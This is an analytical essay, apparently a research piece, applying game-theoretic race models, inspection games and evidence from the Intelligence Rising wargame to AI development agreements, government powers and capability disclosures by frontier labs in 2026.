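In the second turn, a competitor releases a model with equivalent abilities and few safety constraints, and anyone can download it. The government loses the leverage it had in the first turn, since even seizing FlowGPT's developer would not remove the competitor's model from circulation. RAND wrote the champion and the competitor into the scenario, so the exercises can't show how often governments get into this position. But in all three countries, one of the issues that dominated discussion was how to deal with the champion, which is a good reason to include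 b in a model.

### American powers in late 2026

By early December 2026, the US government had not nationalized any AI company, but it had formed partnerships and issued a binding order. In May, the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). That month, Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let federal officials evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). In both cases, the companies still decided what to build and how quickly.

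The binding order came on 12 June. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains that the government used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing public access altogether. The order applied to a finished model and did not limit training, so it reduced the rewards of racing without directly slowing anyone down. A codebook should therefore record which stage of development an order affects.

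The order's legal basis was uncertain. Bullock describes the powers behind it as improvised and potentially questionable, because they were not written with frontier AI in mind, and adds that Anthropic had no due process. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that an agency's authority to constrain AI research must come from Congress. They also think the First Amendment, which protects free speech, likely covers a model's algorithms but not its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. In the race model, doubts like these make an order harder to impose or less likely to succeed, much like the extra dice checks in Intelligence Rising.

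Two bills from July 2026 would provide clearer powers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors from both parties. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident, but it would not let the Secretary stop training. So only the FRONTIER Act would give the state something like the race model's order to go Safe, and only in an emergency.

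The White House has preferred cooperation. According to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". It asks the companies for four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight, and leaves room for later legislation.

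None of the four labels fits the accord, since the government gains no ownership, no share of a project and no final say. The accord could still matter if its audits made each project safer. Suppose the audits cut the risk from each of two American companies from 20 percentage points to 10, while a foreign rival still added 20. All three would race, but the total risk would be 40% and the state's payoff would be 40, the same as after a takeover. This would require a large improvement from companies that mostly regulate themselves.

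Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu. In June, he had already called for governments to have the power to block dangerous AI systems (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out principles for legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can be used to improve itself, and the overall pace of the frontier. Under these principles, the government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

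Anthropic has taken some smaller steps on its own. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable ones. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

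In the baseline model, a company that slows down alone loses 14 points. Amodei thinks that good practices also benefit a responsible company by attracting staff and sometimes customers, and that competitors then copy them. If that benefit were worth more than 14 points, both companies would go Safe and the state would not need to intervene. Amodei supports legislation, which suggests that the benefit is not yet large enough, and acknowledges in the essay that commercial competition can also push companies towards less safety.

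Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In the model, if the state orders both of its companies to go Safe while the foreign rival, C, races, the state's payoff stays at 26.7, so it gains nothing from the order unless it has a further reason to fear disaster. But because this is an exact tie, anything that slows C makes the order worthwhile. If C's weights were half as large, the state would get 40 with the order, compared with 32 without it. Amodei's September essay similarly combined a slower pace at home with export controls and efforts to coordinate with China on safety.

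## Sudden defection from agreements

Coordination with China would help only if both countries kept their agreement. In the few games of Intelligence Rising that produce an agreement to slow down or share development, at least one party usually defects. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that the defector is a team with a lot of research capacity. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until all the safety research is complete, then secretly keeps advancing them.

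Races tend to end in hurried negotiations, and the resulting agreements often collapse into cyberattacks or military conflict in the final minutes of the game. Deception can bring down an agreement even in the few games where companies are also nationalized.

The way facilitators handle treaties may increase defections. After teams sign one, the facilitator may privately ask each party whether it will comply or try to defect. The facilitator also indicates how easy defecting would be, based on how much effort went into verification. Players normally have to think of a move themselves, but here the facilitator offers them one, and a team that had meant to comply may start to wonder what it could gain by defecting. Teams can also defect without being asked, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues link the Microsoft example to the ordinary rule that lets teams act in secret. The question is optional,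 so the designers could measure its effect by asking it in only half of their games. Coders should record whether each defection followed such a question.

The "at least one" condition is also easy to meet when several parties sign. If each of four parties had a 30% chance of defecting, independently of the others, 76% of treaties would have a defector, although most parties would keep their word. A modeller needs the rate for each party, which the published account doesn't give.

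### Repeating the race

The baseline model cannot represent a sudden defection from an agreement. A and B choose once, simultaneously, so the model treats a developer that promises Safe and then chooses Fast the same as one that never promised anything. To represent defection, the model needs a stage in which the developers agree, a later period in which one of them can break the agreement, and a rule for when the other finds out.

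The simplest way to add sudden defection to a race model is to repeat the race and treat the payoffs as amounts per period. Suppose A and B have agreed to go Safe, and at the end of every period each sees what the other did. If either goes Fast, both go Fast in every later period. Let d be the discount factor, the weight a developer puts on the next period relative to this one. At d = 0.9, 100 points in the next period count as 90 now.

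A developer that keeps the agreement gets 50 in every period. One that breaks it gets 64 once and 30 from then on, which is worth an average of (1 − d)64 + 30d per period. Restraint therefore holds if

50 ≥ (1 − d)64 + 30d, or d ≥ 14/34, about 0.41.

The threat to race is credible because Fast is the better reply to a rival that is already racing. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) proves more generally that two parties can keep a contract in equilibrium if they are patient enough, every breach is detected, and mutual defection is a credible threat. Even patient parties may not reach an agreement, though, because racing from the start is also an equilibrium.

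In this calculation, a disaster is one bad period, after which the race resumes. If a disaster ended everything, the threshold would fall to about 0.32, because a developer that raced would also risk every later period.

On these numbers, reasonably patient players should rarely defect. At d = 0.9, breaking the agreement is worth about 33 per period and keeping it is worth 50. If the teams in Intelligence Rising care about later turns, something must be weakening the punishment.

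### When a breach decides the race

Racing in response to a breach works only if the other developer can still catch up. Suppose a breach has a probability q of settling the race in the defector's favour, in which case it continues to get 64 in every period. Otherwise both race and get 30. Restraint now requires

50 ≥ (1 − d)64 + d[64q + 30(1 − q)],

which simplifies to d(1 − q) ≥ 14/34. At d = 0.9, the agreement holds only while q is at most about 0.54. Even a developer that valued the future as much as the present would defect once q passed 0.59.

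A payoff of 64 is modest for a decisive breach, because the other developer still has a one-in-five chance of winning. If the defector instead took the whole prize, with only its own 20% risk of disaster, it would get 80 per period, and the agreement would fail once q passed 0.37.

The value of q plausibly rises during a game. Rivals have several turns to notice and respond if a team gains a secret lead early, but they may have none if it gains one just before radically transformative AI. If q started at 0.1 and rose by 0.1 each turn, two developers with d = 0.9 would find the agreement worth keeping for five turns and worth breaking in the sixth.

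But this explanation assumes that the developers don't look ahead. If both can work out that the agreement will fail in the sixth turn, neither has a reason to keep it in the fifth, because both will race in the next turn regardless. The same reasoning applies to the fourth turn, and so on back to the first.

An agreement can survive this problem if nobody knows when a breach will become decisive. Suppose q is zero until a breakthrough raises it to 1, and the breakthrough has a chance h of arriving in each period. Until then, restraint holds if d(1 − h) is at least 0.41, so at d = 0.9 it holds for h up to 54%. Once both developers learn that the breakthrough has arrived, they start racing immediately. In the game record, a stable agreement would collapse in a single turn.

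A similar calculation applies to US elections. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the turn after a change of president often brings actions that break with earlier agreements. The chance h that a new government will abandon the treaty makes every party less willing to keep it in the meantime.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a physical reason for q to rise during a pause. In Gan's illustrative scenario, two countries stop developing more capable AI, but their stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though the visible gap has not changed. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover a breach and restart its own programme.

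Gan solves the game separately for each date at which the countries review the agreement, so the unravelling problem doesn't arise. Gan also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is decisive. In the same scenario, if the follower broke the agreement on the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would still be first to build AI that outperforms human experts in every field. Whether q is high therefore depends on whether a country can turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage, such as a military one.

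Late defections could also be an artefact of the game. Players know when a session is about to end, and nobody can punish them after the last turn, so d is effectively zero. Designers could avoid this by ending the game at random. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives each round from the fifth onwards a 20% chance of being the last, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.8. Teams may also break agreements late simply because they sign them late. A coder can check this by recording how many turns pass between the signature and the breach.

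### What inspections have to achieve

Verification makes it more likely that the other side discovers a breach in time to respond. Researchers have modelled this problem since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned studies of inspection as a game between an inspector and a state that might cheat.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, describes a simple version. A state gets 0 if it complies with a treaty, gains g if it cheats without being detected, and loses b if the inspectors catch it. If β is the chance that they miss a violation, the state complies when

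β < b/(b + g).

In the baseline model, a developer gains 14 points by cheating undetected. If detection leads straight to a full race, a developer that is caught loses 20 points, because it receives 30 instead of 50. Inspectors therefore need to catch just over 41% of breaches (14/34) to deter cheating. The repeated race has the same threshold, because missed breaches and impatience both make the punishment count for less. If a developer that was caught also faced sanctions worth 20 points, a detection rate of 26% would be enough.

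Real inspectors may also accuse a state that has complied. When Avenhaus adds false alarms to the model, reliable compliance is no longer an equilibrium. An inspector who was sure the state was complying would stop checking to avoid false alarms, and the state could then cheat. The state will comply again if the inspector publicly commits to checking every time, with a known rate of false alarms. An AI treaty would therefore need to fix its inspections in advance rather than leave them to the parties' discretion.

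Inspectors also have to decide when to visit. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) models how to spread a limited number of inspections over a fixed period, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends the model to states that may cheat more than once. In an example with three periods and one inspection, a state wants to cheat once, can see when the visit happens, and would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding. By von Stengel's formulas, the inspector should visit in the first period with a probability of 25%, in the second with 25%, and in the third with 50%. If the inspector commits to this schedule, the state complies until the visit and then cheats if any time remains. Time remains in half of cases, and the other side would then see a sudden breach by a state that had been waiting for its chance.

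Hiding inspections helps deter cheating. In another of Avenhaus's models, a thorough inspection at the end of the year always finds any breach, an extra inspection takes place earlier, and the state gains more the longer its cheating goes undetected. If the extra inspection never makes a mistake and the state can see it happen, deterrence requires a penalty of at least half the gain from a full year of undetected cheating. That drops to about 37% if the state can't see the inspection.

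Gan adds the cost of monitoring. A secret advance has a payoff of 3.2 if it succeeds, compared with 2.5 for cooperation and 1.0 for a race, so a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter it. At that level, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. As the time to respond shrinks, the countries need more intensive monitoring to keep the same chance of detection. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than they gain by cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents any agreement. With a two-month delay between discovering a breach and responding, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9.

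These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. Rivals that are closer together have less time. For example, if the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost.

More danger does not always make an agreement more stable. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with those of the underlying scenario, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, and the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a breach. Its threat to restart is therefore empty, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible after about six months, once safety research has made a race less deadly.

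### Whether inspectors could find a secret AI project

Research on verifying AI agreements is mostly about what inspectors could detect, not how often they would detect it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the problem into stopping violations at monitored sites, keeping new chips from going to unmonitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect inspectors to manage the first two, because inspectors can shut down a monitored site and only a handful of companies can make advanced AI chips.

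Finding hidden chips is the weak point. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI project that used public sources to locate 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. The project looked only for large sites, so a government with spies and inspectors should do better. But if developers learn to build dangerous systems with less computing power, they can use smaller sites that are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. In the model, both the chance of a missed breach and q would then rise over time.

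The treaty that Microsoft breaks in Intelligence Rising restricts research, which may leave fewer physical traces than a large data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking such limits, including some for finding covert projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concedes that many of the ideal technical methods don't exist yet, but argues that physical access to data centres can often replace them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) finds that the available mechanisms vary in maturity, and calls for more research and testing before the two countries rely on them. None of this work provides a detection rate that a modeller could use instead of the 41%.

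Another proposal is to build devices into AI chips that report how the chips are used or block forbidden uses. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calculates when an agreement based on such devices would be stable. If winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, losing is worth nothing, and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, a state should defect only if going first gives it at least a 74% chance of winning. With the baseline model's numbers, where winning is worth twice as much as restraint and a full race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, the threshold would be 83%.

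Whether chips report violations or block them affects how an agreement breaks down. If the chips only report violations, the other side can respond quickly, which keeps q low. But both sides have large stocks of unrestricted chips that they can immediately switch to forbidden work, so one breach can set off a very fast race. If the chips block violations, breaches should be rarer. But a state that got around the block would be racing against rivals whose chips were still restricted, so q would be high.

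### A new action or new timing

Most defections don't require a new action in the model. The defector goes Fast, as any racing developer does, but it has previously promised to go Safe, and the other side learns of the breach only later, when it may be too late to respond. The promise and the delayed discovery change the order of play and the information structure. Adding "Defect" to the list alongside Fast would include the same choice twice under different names.

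A developer could also prepare to defect while keeping to the agreement, for example by hiding chips in unregistered buildings. This would not make its AI more capable or more dangerous yet, but it would raise q later. When d is 0.9 and q is 0.3, the agreement holds. If one period of unnoticed preparation raised q to 0.7, breaking the agreement would be worth about 55 per period instead of 43. A developer would be willing to give up as much as 43 of its 50 points in that period to prepare, and an inspector who checked only whether it was going Safe or Fast would not notice the preparation. Coders can look for preparation by checking the earlier moves of each team that defects. If these teams have often hidden chips or argued for weaker inspections a turn or two before defecting, the model needs a third action for preparation.

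## Public disclosure of capabilities and research

A developer can voluntarily publish its methods, share its safety research, or announce how capable its unreleased systems are. Sometimes a rival or an employee reveals this information instead. These moves have different and sometimes opposite effects on a race, so grouping them under a single "public disclosure" label would hide most of what a modeller needs.

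### Four kinds of disclosure

A codebook can separate the moves by asking what other developers could do afterwards that they couldn't do before.

| Label | What others learn | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability publication | How to build a more capable system | Rivals' weights rise |
| Safety publication | How to make a system less dangerous | Each project adds less risk |
| Progress disclosure | How far the discloser has got | Rivals know more, and know it sooner |
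| Exposure | What someone else was hiding | A secret comes out without its owner's consent |

The test methods the American company published in the earlier invented turn are a safety publication. An announcement that its next model had passed those tests would be a progress disclosure. One document can contain both, so coders should split it by content. They should also note whether outsiders could check the claim and, for an exposure, whether the speaker belonged to the organisation, since an employee may know more than a rival and has less reason to exaggerate.

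### Openness and secrecy in Intelligence Rising

According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the technology companies in Intelligence Rising almost always end up racing when all research is public. The companies recruit researchers, poach them from competitors, and favour projects that increase their research capacity. This shows that openness doesn't prevent a race, but not that it causes one, because the facilitators give no comparable rate for games in which companies kept their research secret.

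Publication can also lead several teams to finish the race at about the same time. In one example, a basic research breakthrough becomes public and multiple companies then put much of their capacity into radically transformative AI. Each additional team that deploys adds another safety roll. If each roll had a 20% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 36% with two teams and 49% with three. The facilitator sometimes introduces the breakthrough as an independent discovery, so a coder should record a capability publication only when a team chose to publish.

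Secrecy can also be dangerous. The facilitators found that states' build-up of military power could be less destabilising than their build-up of cyber power. They suggest this may be because teams inevitably build military power in public but can often build cyber power through private actions. Players also seemed to think that using cyber power broke fewer norms, and cyber power lets a team steal research, so either of these could also explain the difference. A better test of visibility would compare games in which teams built cyber power openly with games in which they built it secretly.

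In most games, teams use underhand tactics in private while publicly calling out other teams' unethical behaviour. But each team plays a whole company or government, so nobody plays an employee who might expose their own employer. A designer who wanted to study whistleblowing would have to add that role.

### What publication does to the race

Publishing capability research matters most when one developer is far ahead. Suppose A has ten times B's resources in the baseline model, so its weights are 10 for Safe and 40 for Fast. B still does better by racing, but A does better with Safe, which gives it an expected payoff of 57.1, compared with 54.5 for Fast. A is already likely to win, so it gains more by reducing the danger. With only B racing, the total risk is 20%. If A publishes its methods and B catches up completely, both race, the risk doubles to 40%, and A's payoff falls to 30.

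When B races, A prefers Safe only if its resources are more than eight times B's. A publication that narrows the gap from fifty times to ten would not change either developer's choice, but one that narrows it from ten to seven would make A race too. With these payoffs, A would never publish. If players of leading companies often publish anyway, the modeller should look for a benefit that the payoffs omit, such as easier recruiting of researchers.

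Publishing safety research is easier to explain. Suppose A and B are equal again and A discovers how to cut a Fast project's risk from 20 percentage points to 10. If A keeps the method to itself, both race with a total risk of 30%, and each can expect 35 points. If A publishes and B adopts the method, the total risk is 20% and each can expect 40 points. A gains 5 points by helping its rival, because B's accidents would hurt A too.

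However, safety research may reveal how to build more capable systems, which the facilitators of Intelligence Rising give as a reason for not publishing it. With these numbers, A should withhold the method if publishing it would raise B's Fast weight from 4 to more than about 5.1. Publishing also won't help if B doesn't use the research. The facilitators mention developers who ignore published safety work, lack the technical capacity to apply it, or run out of time to adapt it to their own systems.

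Safety research can restart a race. If each Fast project added 40 points of risk, both developers would go Safe and get 50 each. A published method that cut the figure to 30 would take it below the threshold of 37.5, and both would go Fast. The total risk would rise from zero to 60%, and each developer's payoff would fall to 20. This supports combining safety publications with limits on speed rather than keeping the research secret, since the method would make the world safer if nobody changed speed in response.

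### How late discovery weakens an agreement

Progress disclosures and exposures change the information structure but not the weights or the risks. This change affects the repeated race, where restraint depends on the other side noticing a breach, but not the one-shot baseline.

Suppose a breach takes L periods to come to light. The defector gets 64 in each of those periods and 30 in every period afterwards. With a discount factor of d, that is worth an average of (1 − d^L)64 + 30d^L per period, so restraint holds if

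50 ≥ (1 − d^L)64 + 30d^L, or d^L ≥ 14/34, about 0.41.

To keep an agreement with a lag of one period, developers need a d of at least 0.41, the same as in the repeated race without extra delay. The minimum rises to 0.64 with a lag of two periods and 0.80 with a lag of four. Developers with d = 0.9 could keep an agreement with a lag of up to eight periods.

An employee who might speak up makes the lag unpredictable. If a breach has a chance v of coming out at the end of each period, restraint holds when

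v ≥ 0.7(1 − d)/d.

At d = 0.9, v needs to be only about 8%. A breach would then stay secret for nearly 13 periods on average, longer than the eight that the agreement could tolerate with a fixed lag. The agreement can tolerate this longer average because a would-be defector cares most about the near future, and exposure could come in the first period. Protection for whistleblowers could therefore help an agreement considerably even if most secrets lasted for years.

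A voluntary progress disclosure is weaker because a developer breaking an agreement can publish last year's figures. Such disclosure shortens L only if others can tell when the figures are false or out of date.

### A race against a safety threshold

The lag calculation assumes that the other developer catches up as soon as it discovers the breach. Fudenberg and Koh drop that assumption in their September 2026 model, where a firm that races in secret builds a lead it can keep.

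In this model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, the chance of disaster at each moment rises or stays the same as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If a firm above the threshold pauses, its system remains dangerous until the threshold catches up.

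Each firm's profit is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β. Profit rises with a firm's own progress and falls with its rival's. When both advance together, both profits grow at rate α − β.

Suppose both firms start level, on the safety threshold. They can race, or they can pace, advancing at speed g and staying on the threshold without risk. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing with the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would give racing the same value as the actual, changing rate does.

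Two comparisons determine what happens. If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If one firm paces while its rival races, it gives up the larger amount of (1 − g)α, because pacing does not slow the rival. These two amounts are the cutoffs. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium if firms see each other's progress | Can pacing survive if progress is hidden? |
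|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing | No |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Racing or pacing | Only if the lag is short enough |
| Above 1 | Pacing | Yes, whatever the lag |

In the middle region, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a firm that starts slightly ahead. If the firm slows down until its rival draws level, and the rival keeps racing throughout, the firm gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit. Racing from the start would give it 0.3448, so it races. If the rival will pace once the two are level, slowing down is better.

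If safety starts far behind, a leader may race forever, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth while staying exposed to disaster. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that stay on the threshold can advance more quickly. In the baseline model, a safety publication had the opposite effect and restarted the race. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's threshold raises the speed at which firms can advance without danger, whereas the baseline method only makes the fast option less dangerous. Even so, racing can remain an equilibrium when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

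Hidden capabilities are modeled as a lag between building an AI model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that starts racing in secret gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond. If the rival then races too, the first firm keeps its lead and earns higher profits until a disaster occurs.

Pacing can survive a longer lag when the danger is greater. With the same α, β and g, a discount rate of 3 as in the example, and a constant hazard above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum lag of 0.20 units of time when the hazard is 0.7 and 0.61 units when it is 0.9. One unit is the time a racing firm takes to add one unit of capability. A firm that raced secretly for 0.61 units would gain a lead that raised its profits by about 36%, compared with a level race, for as long as the race lasted.

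Transparency makes pacing possible in this model but doesn't guarantee it. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so two firms that can fully see each other's work may still race because each expects the other to. The model also treats a hidden system as harmless until it is deployed. If developers use their strongest systems internally, perhaps to build the next ones, the danger starts during the lag. A modeller who thinks this is likely could let hidden capability add to the hazard, which would make secret racing more dangerous for everyone, including the defector.

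### When knowledge makes a race more dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and public knowledge of capabilities can limit the precautions the leader takes. Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ, and the leader chooses precautions s. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own precautions to just under s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, compared with s(1 − e) if the leader wins, where e is the level of enmity. The runner-up does better by overtaking if s is larger than Δ/e, so a leader who wants to stay ahead can take precautions only up to Δ/e, which is hardly any if the teams are close in capability.

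In one example, two teams have full enmity (e = 1) and capabilities that vary between 0 and 4. If neither team knows either capability, both take full precautions and there is no risk. If each knows only its own, the risk is about 8%, and if both capabilities are public, it is about 23%. Disclosure raises the risk here because teams that learn they are close rivals take fewer precautions.

At other parameter values, learning a rival's capability lowers the risk instead of raising it. If capabilities vary only between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is about 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both are public. A team that learns it is well ahead can take more care than it would have risked without knowing. The risk would be zero if neither team knew any capability, even its own, but a real developer can hardly avoid knowing how capable its own systems are, so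 the useful comparison is between knowing one capability and knowing both.

Fudenberg and Koh cite Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) on how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety. For a simple example in the baseline model, suppose A does not know whether it has ten times B's resources or the same amount, and B races in either case. If A thinks the two cases are equally likely, it races too, and the total risk is 40%. If B revealed its true strength, A would go Safe whenever it was far ahead, and the average risk would fall to 30%.

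If A is instead 90% sure that it is far ahead, it chooses Safe without disclosure, and the risk is 20%. Disclosure would make A race in the 10% of cases where B is its equal, so the average risk would rise to 22%. A's choice changes when it is about 84% sure that it is far ahead. News of a rival's strength therefore raises the risk mainly when the leader was already confident enough of its lead to choose Safe.

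Several assumptions separate these results from Fudenberg and Koh's. The most important is whether teams can respond to each other's choices. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that learns its rival's capability makes one choice, and the game ends. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm keeps watching its rival and can speed up if the rival does, so the rival has a reason to hold back. Their firms also start level and know it, so there is no news about relative strength to alarm them, and the lag hides only changes in speed.

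Coders could test this distinction by recording, for each progress disclosure, whether an agreement was in force and how close the leading teams were. If both accounts are right, the race should tend to speed up after close rivals without an agreement disclose their progress, and agreements should last longer when their members regularly disclose their progress.

### Anthropic's figures of December 2026

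Real developers have begun to disclose their progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, discloses the company's record of pretraining loss and proposes using the measure in shared safety standards. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training, so lower is better. Pachocki admitted that publishing the record "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

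Anthropic answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) described the release of the company's own loss curve as "responding in kind" and offered to collaborate on shared measures. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. The curve also included three unreleased models.

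| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |
| Fable 5.2 (released) | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The index combines many benchmarks. The November model leads Fable 5.2 by 6.9 points, more than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

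A coder would enter Anthropic as the actor, other developers as those it acts on, and shared measures for pacing as the stated aim. The coder would mark the move as open, label the loss curve and the index as progress disclosure, and leave the result empty until other developers have had time to respond. OpenAI's earlier disclosure gets the same label, and its result would include Anthropic's reply twelve days later. The coder shouldn't infer that Anthropic published only to reciprocate, since outsiders had also been asking for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, had called on Anthropic and other labs to follow OpenAI's example.

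Parts of the release need other labels. Kaplan also published misalignment scores for four models that had gone through the same later training, and the scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This counts as a safety publication because other developers could use the evidence that stronger base models may be easier to align, though Kaplan called it preliminary. On the same day, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer. His statement is a progress disclosure about efficiency, but a strict coder might also call it a capability publication, because rivals could learn from it that they can reach the frontier with less computing power than they may have thought. 机器之心 points out that California and New York use 10^26 operations as a threshold in their AI laws, so an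 inspector who looked only for training runs above it would miss most of these models.

Outsiders learned about the August model after a lag of three to four months and about the November model within about five weeks. But the lag could be different for the next model. Anthropic also chose what to show, and a company breaking an agreement could choose differently.

A developer could keep to a limit on loss and still advance substantially, because loss figures come from the stage before reinforcement learning, which now produces much of a model's ability. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's index (137 against 149). Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that capability among open-weight models with the same loss still rises about half as fast as it does at the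 open-weight frontier.

Kaplan also points out that a developer can easily make its loss look worse. Customers don't pay for low loss, and small changes to training can raise it without harming the finished product. To understate a broad capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor has a better chance of catching the lie. In game theory, a signal that is easy to fake carries little information when the sender has a reason to mislead. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

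Outside evaluators could make any of these figures more believable. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to letting evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. Fudenberg and Koh cite such evaluators as one way firms could shorten the lag. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, who would verify safety practices and report incidents. It also publishes figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A coder would record these figures as another progress disclosure.

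OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different data, so nobody can use their loss curves to tell who is ahead, but each curve shows when its developer speeds up. This is an accidental advantage, because knowing when a rival speeds up helps firms keep an agreement in Fudenberg and Koh's model, while knowing relative strength is harmful in *Racing to the Precipice*. The capability index shows more about relative strength. It puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4, almost ten points below Anthropic's November model, although Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones. The two companies have not yet agreed on a limit, so neither loss curve can reveal a breach.

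## Theft and attack by the side that is behind

A developer that discovers a breach of an agreement too late to catch up by racing can only steal the leader's work or attack the leader's project. Players of Intelligence Rising do both, whether or not anyone has broken an agreement.

### From espionage to blockade

Early in a game, teams often use their cyber power for espionage. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that governments do this more than companies do, and that they steal intellectual property or sabotage research. In one example, the Chinese government breaks into Alphabet's systems, monitors its research and copies some of it. In another, the US government and Microsoft jointly target a secret Tencent project to build radically transformative AI. States also use older methods, such as bribing a rival company's employees.

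Cyber operations are often decisive late in a game. Occasionally one side gains such a large advantage that the game ends before anyone builds radically transformative AI. More often, one bloc leads in AI research while the other leads in cyber power and steals what the first has built. The facilitators found this split surprisingly common. Even companies and states that have pooled their defences can lose on a die roll. A successful theft on the final turn has led to further attacks in some games and to sudden negotiations in others. Sometimes nobody responds, and both blocs deploy and roll for safety.

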